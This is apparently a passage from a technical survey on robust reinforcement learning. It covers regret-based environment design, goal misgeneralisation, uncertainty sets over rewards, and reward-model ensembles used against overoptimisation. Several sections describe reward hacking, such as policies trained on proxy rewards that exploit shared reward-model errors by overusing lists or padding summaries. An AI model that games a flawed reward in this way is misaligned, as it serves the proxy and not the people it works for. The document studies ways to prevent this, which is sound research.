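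Most estimates of regret rely on the value network, which predicts the return the current policy will earn from each state. Jiang and colleagues describe two of them. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the network's average prediction over the episode from the highest return achieved so far on the level. Positive value loss averages how far the policy did better than the network predicted, ignoring the steps where it did worse. Because positive value loss reflects only what the current policy achieves, it can miss a better strategy that the policy has not tried.

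In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both scores on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. Neither reliably picked out levels that the policy solved only some of the time, and Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the policy's success rate. Much of the training therefore went into levels the policy had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the value network predicts poorly when the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Exact regret worked well in settings where they could compute it.

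They propose scoring levels by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the policy's success rate. A level scores 0.25 if the policy solves it half the time, 0.09 if it solves it 90% of the time, and zero if it always or never solves it. This rule beat the regret-based methods in several navigation tasks. But a mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches the cheese in many of the mazes that would reveal its wrong goal, so those mazes would score zero, as unsolvable ones do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this rule for goal misgeneralisation.

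Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They added a key and a locked door to random mazes, but the agent could ignore both in all but a small fraction of them. On test mazes that required the key, replay with either of the older estimates did extremely badly, and the p(1 − p) rule also did poorly.

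Their own estimate uses the value network's predictions along the way. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions V are correct, then

regret ≥ max over n of [ discounted reward in the first n steps + γⁿ·V(sₙ) ] − V(s₀)

where sₙ is the state after n steps. Another policy could have repeated those steps and then carried on from sₙ as the current policy usually does. Suppose the predicted return is 0.2 at the start and 0.7 after ten steps, when the agent happens to have picked up the key. Ignoring discounting, the regret is at least 0.5, even if the agent then wanders off and earns nothing. No run has to succeed for the bound to show this.

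But a learned value network can be too optimistic and give a high score to an unsolvable maze. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the policy has never solved. Like the p(1 − p) rule, this would discard a revealing maze in which the mouse goes to the corner every time. The estimate should help more when the policy still reaches the cheese occasionally.

With the new estimate, replay did much better on the key mazes. A method that builds each maze as the agent explores it did better still, and its lead grew with the size of the maze, but it took about four times as long to train.

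Other methods use more computation or don't estimate regret at all. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method called FARR trains a separate policy to find the best return for every level it scores, which takes a lot of computation when learning is slow. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. This measures learning progress directly but doesn't estimate regret, so the guarantee for minimax regret doesn't apply.

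### When maximum regret cannot fall any further

Exact regret can also cause trouble when the agent cannot see everything that matters. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes whatever it learns.

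Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9. A policy that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 in them, which is less than its regret in the T-mazes. So the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent never learns to solve the others. Its policy still minimises the maximum regret, because no policy can have a maximum regret below 1.

The guarantee against goal misgeneralisation weakens in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest average regret achievable on the deployment levels. If the agent meets only ordinary mazes after deployment, g = 1 − 0 = 1. The best return is 0.9, so being within 1 of optimal guarantees nothing.

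Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve a series of games:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimise the maximum regret over the rest, changing only behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every level.

In the next round, the agent learns to solve the ordinary mazes, but it still guesses in the T-mazes, so its overall maximum regret stays at 1. Each round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and cannot raise the maximum regret over the remaining levels.

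They tested a practical version, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling it earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others it can't, and the stakes are ten times as high. Guessing in a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret in a visible level is never more than 2. Ordinary replay trained almost entirely on the hidden levels and failed the visible ones. ReMiDi solved every visible level, and both methods were right about one time in 64 on the hidden ones.

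The researchers designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Inaccurate regret estimates partly hide the problem. They rely on the best return the agent has achieved, which may be well below the best possible, so the adversary is less likely to choose levels where regret can't be removed. Better estimates would make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of events could have occurred in an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but it would be hard to do in larger ones.

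### If the reward is wrong in the rare levels

All of these methods assume that the reward is reliable in the levels the adversary finds. The mouse unlearns "go to the corner" only because the reward function correctly rewards reaching the cheese in other places. But designers are most likely to get the reward wrong in situations they rarely thought about, as with the robot whose designer never considered lava.

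Regret-based training could make such a mistake worse. Suppose the designers' code recognises cheese by its colour, and a few mazes contain a yellow floor tile close to the start. The code rewards stepping on the tile, so a mouse that walks past it to the real cheese appears to have regret. The adversary would select these mazes, and training would teach the mouse to look for yellow tiles. Under ordinary training, these mazes might have been too rare to affect what the mouse learned.

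Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels. For example, the adversary could choose a level together with a reward from the uncertainty set R. But the mouse can see the maze but not the true reward, so if the plausible rewards conflict, no policy can have zero regret under all of them. The adversary might then keep returning to the levels where the rewards conflict most, and learning could stall there as it does in the T-mazes.

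## How large the set of plausible rewards should be

A worst-case guarantee covers only the rewards in the uncertainty set. If the set is too small, the true reward may lie outside it, and the policy can do much worse than the designers expected. Making the set too large sacrifices performance to protect against rewards that nobody has reason to expect.

Both mistakes are possible in the example with policies A, B and C. Suppose r1 is the designers' best estimate, and the set contains every reward on the straight line from r1 through r2, up to s times the distance between them. The set ends at r2 when s = 1 and extends twice as far when s = 2. Under the last reward in the set, A is worth 12 − 12s, B is worth 8 − 4s and C is worth 5.

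| Size of the set, s | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A | A |
| 0.6 | B | 5/6 A, 1/6 B |
| 1 | C | 3/8 A, 5/8 B |
| 2 | C | 7/8 B, 1/8 C |

With s = 0.25, A has a guaranteed value of 9, but it earns 0 if the true reward is r2. With s = 2, maximin selects C, which earns 7 less than A if the estimate is correct. The minimax-regret policy changes more gradually as the set grows, but at s = 2 it also earns less than A under r1, about 7.6 compared with 12.

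### The frontier between estimated and worst-case performance

Maximin treats the designers' best estimate as just one more member of the set. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), give it a separate role. They maximise

λ · (value under the estimate) + (1 − λ) · (lowest value over R)

With λ = 1 the designers trust the estimate completely, and with λ = 0 they use maximin. Choosing λ amounts to choosing the size of the set because value is linear in the reward, so this objective equals the lowest value over a smaller set made up of the averages λ·(estimate) + (1 − λ)·r for every r in R. In the example, if R ends at r2, a weight of λ selects the same policy as maximin with s = 1 − λ.

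A policy is on the frontier if no other policy with the same worst-case value does better under the estimate. Xu and Mannor prove that every such policy maximises the weighted sum for some λ, and they compute the whole frontier in one run. Duality turns the worst case into a linear expression, so each λ gives a linear program. The constraints are the same for every λ, so as λ changes, the solution moves between corners of one fixed region. The algorithm starts from the maximin policy with the highest estimated value. At each step it moves to the neighbouring corner that gains the most estimated value per unit of worst-case value lost, and it stops when no move raises the estimated value.

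In the example with s = 1, the method starts at C. Moving to B gains 3 points under r1 and loses 1 in the worst case, while moving to A gains 7 and loses 5, so the method moves to B first. Moving from B to A then gains 4 and loses 4. The choice is therefore C for λ below 1/4, B for λ between 1/4 and 1/2, and A for λ above 1/2. The number of corners can grow exponentially in theory, but Xu and Mannor note that the method works well in practice.

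They applied it to a machine whose running cost rises and becomes more uncertain with wear. The policy that was best for the estimated costs had an estimated total cost of 16.8 and a worst case of 29.3. The maximin policy had an estimated total cost of 18.8 and a worst case of 25.7, so it raised the estimated cost and cut the worst case by about 12% each. Designers who see the whole curve can choose a point on it without guessing λ in advance. But the curve depends on R, and Xu and Mannor acknowledge that people often choose R by an ad hoc rule.

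The method requires known transition probabilities. Without them, the best policy may depend on how the agent reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's example, one action is worth 5 for certain, and another is worth 8 by the best estimate but 4 in the worst case. With λ = 1/2, the second action is better if the agent's path leads to this state under both the best estimate and the worst case, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. If the path leads there only in the worst case, the estimate of 8 doesn't matter, and the first action is better because 5 is more than 4.

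### When the true reward lies just outside the set

A small error in the set does only limited damage. To see how much, measure returns as averages per step, by multiplying each occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that its frequencies add up to one. Suppose the true reward r* differs from some member r of the set by at most ε at every state-action pair. For a policy f,

r*·f ≥ r·f − ε

so the policy earns at least its guaranteed value minus ε. For regret, let g be the best policy under r*. Then

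r*·g − r*·f = (r·g − r·f) + (r* − r)·(g − f)

Because r is in the set, the first bracket is at most the policy's maximum regret. The last term is at most 2ε. Regret therefore exceeds its guaranteed limit by at most 2ε, which is the per-step version of the bound given earlier.

The extra regret reaches 2ε only if the two policies never visit the same state-action pair. If half of their visits coincide, it is at most ε. If the error is the same for every pair, the guaranteed value falls by ε but regret does not change.

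These bounds are useful only if ε, the largest error at any state-action pair, is small. If a pair never appears in the data, its reward could be almost anything, so designers who build the set from data alone cannot bound ε.

### Low training error and high regret

Designers can usually measure the proxy's average error on data like its training data, but a small average error doesn't rule out large regret. Suppose 99.99% of that data consists of a familiar action worth 1 point, which the proxy scores correctly. The remaining 0.01% consists of a rare action that is worth −5 but that the proxy scores at 2. The average error is only 0.0007 points, yet a policy trained on this proxy always takes the rare action, so its regret is 6. Making the rare action rarer would bring the average error closer to zero without reducing the regret.

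Data that covers every pair helps in principle. If each pair makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is a, no single error can exceed a/m, so the regret of the best policy under the proxy is at most 2a/m. But if m is 0.01%, keeping this limit below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005.

A KL penalty also makes it possible to bound the true reward lost by training on the proxy instead of the true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that this loss is at most the product of a constant, the proxy's root-mean-square error on the original model's responses, and the standard deviation of the true reward. In general, the constant is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute value of any score and β is the strength of the penalty. For M = 5 and β = 1 it is about 22,000, so the bound has little practical value unless the proxy's error is tiny.

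The exponential appears because training with this penalty weights each response by exp(score/β). A response that the proxy overrates by 3 points becomes about 20 times too likely relative to correctly scored ones when β = 1, and about 400 times when β = 0.5.

Comparisons make the problem worse because they record which response won but not by how much. If raters always prefer one response to another, the usual training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so the data don't determine how large the gap should be. The same paper points out that a reward model's error can therefore be arbitrarily large even if training minimises the loss perfectly.

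### Ways to choose the size

Researchers have chosen the size of the uncertainty set in several ways, some of which need access to the true reward or a substitute for it.

| Method | Does it need the true reward? |
|---|---|
| Cover a chosen share of the posterior | No, but it needs a reliable posterior |
| Compare the proxy with a stronger judge on a pilot sample | Yes, or a judge that can stand in for it |
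| Increase the budget as the policy drifts | Not to measure drift, but to tune how fast the budget grows |
| Try several correlations and keep the best worst-case return | No |
| Try several correlations and keep the best true return | Yes |

Designers with a posterior over reward functions can choose a set that contains the true reward with, say, 95% probability. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level, to avoid committing to a single level.

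A set that contains 95% of the posterior can be much larger than a 95% guarantee requires. Suppose there are 900 state-action pairs, as in the toy data centre, and their rewards have independent normal errors of equal size. A ball that contains the true reward with 95% probability has a radius of about 31 standard deviations. Maximin over this ball subtracts 31 standard deviations of the policy's value from its mean. The percentile criterion subtracts only 1.64 for the same confidence, because the 900 errors are large in total but rarely all lower the value of one particular policy. A ball with a radius of 1.64 standard deviations gives a correct 95% guarantee for that policy's value, even though it almost never contains the true reward. The smaller ball doesn't give the same guarantee for regret, because the best competing policy changes with the reward.

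Wang and colleagues score a modest number of responses from the initial policy with both the proxy and a stronger reward model. The total difference between the two sets of scores for each prompt gives a starting budget. But these responses come from the policy before training has shifted it toward the ones that the proxy overrates most.

**A budget that grows with drift.** The growing budget is meant to correct for this. The inequality behind it limits the proxy's average error under the current policy, for any c > 0, to

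(1/c) · [ KL divergence from the initial policy + log E₀[exp(c · error)] ]

where E₀ is the average over the initial policy's responses. Wang and colleagues measure the divergence during training but treat the last term as a constant.

A pilot sample can badly underestimate that constant. Suppose the proxy is wrong by 20 points on one response in a million and right on all the others. With c = 1, the last term is about 6.2. A sample of 1,000 responses would almost certainly contain no such response, so the estimate of the term would be zero.

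The tuned budget is also hard to interpret as an estimate of the proxy's error. The best setting in the benchmark added 10 times the divergence to the budget. The divergence was about 32 when the judge's score peaked, so this added roughly 325 points for a group of 16 responses, or 20 points per response, in an experiment where the proxy score rose by less than 3. That budget worked well as a training setting, according to the judge, but few people would believe that the proxy was wrong by that much.

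*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses an assumed correlation r between the proxy and the true reward to limit how far the two may differ. The researchers trained a policy for each of several values of r and kept the policy with the best worst-case return, whereas ORPO's published results relied on the true return.

Selecting r by worst-case return is also flawed, because it favors high values. For any policy that improves on the proxy, the guaranteed gain rises with r, since a higher correlation leaves the adversary less freedom. If each policy is scored with the r it was trained on, this method would always select the highest candidate r if training were perfect. The choice of 0.3 for traffic then probably reflects how well training went at each value, and is not evidence of how far to trust the proxy.

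Estimating the correlation r directly would be better. It depends only on behaviour the reference policy already shows, so people could score a random sample of that behaviour and compare their scores with the proxy's. They would still need to give numerical scores, and the estimate would miss rare situations.

### Reward-model ensembles as uncertainty sets

An ensemble of reward models is a finite uncertainty set whose size depends on how much the models happen to disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, first tested this approach against over-optimisation in language models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a larger reward model as the judge, and in some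 runs flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

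Adding equally good reward models makes the minimum rule more cautious and the mean more accurate. If the models' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, averaging n models shrinks the effect of independent errors on the trained policy in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

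### Shared errors

Shared errors were common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models, using different random seeds throughout. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points). Yet on two of the three tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

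Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In a summarisation task, best-of-n responses beat the initial policy's 90% of the time when chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining runs, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble with a shared run, and 85.3% when chosen by a single reward model. Scoring each response by the lowest reward any member gave it generally did worse than the other ways of combining rewards.

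None of the ensembles stopped the policy from exploiting errors shared by all the members. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Its summaries doubled in length when it was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The set of plausible rewards is then too small in the region the policy moves toward.

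The reward models also needed a common zero before their scores could be combined by taking a minimum or a median. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change its predictions about comparisons, but if the constant is −10, that model will probably give the lowest score to every response to the prompt. A small extra term in the training loss fixed this by pulling the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

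### Mixing the estimate with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) applied Xu and Mannor's weighted sum to language models in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. Their reward model has five output heads, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the estimate, and the lowest score from any head supplies the worst case. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

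After 800 training steps, average accuracy on the benchmarks was 2.42 percentage points higher with λ = 0.4 than with the estimate alone, and 2.03 points higher with λ = 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99 and 1.40 points. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the results mainly show that the model lost less ability during training. They are only indirect evidence that it satisfied people's preferences better.

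Part of the benefit may also come from weaker training. Taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, so training changes the policy less. When Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, performance fell least with a constant reward, more with the minimum of several random rewards, and most with a single random reward. Random rewards contain no useful information, so the minimum helped only by limiting the damage. Comparing policies at the same distance from the initial model would separate this effect from the benefit of better identifying which responses to avoid.

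### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later results are mixed. Banerjee and colleagues found that using an ensemble's spread made the outcome of training more consistent. But ensembles scored below ordinary GRPO in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and they improved the true return less than limits on drift did in the experiments with correlated proxies.

Hahami and colleagues argue that the spread is useful only if it is calibrated, so that it matches the size of the models' errors. The usual training loss makes calibration harder because it turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. They recommend recording how confident the raters are and training on the squared difference between predicted and stated confidence. That should improve calibration on responses like those the raters have seen. To detect a bias toward lists that all the models share, the designers would also need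 new labels on the trained policy's responses.
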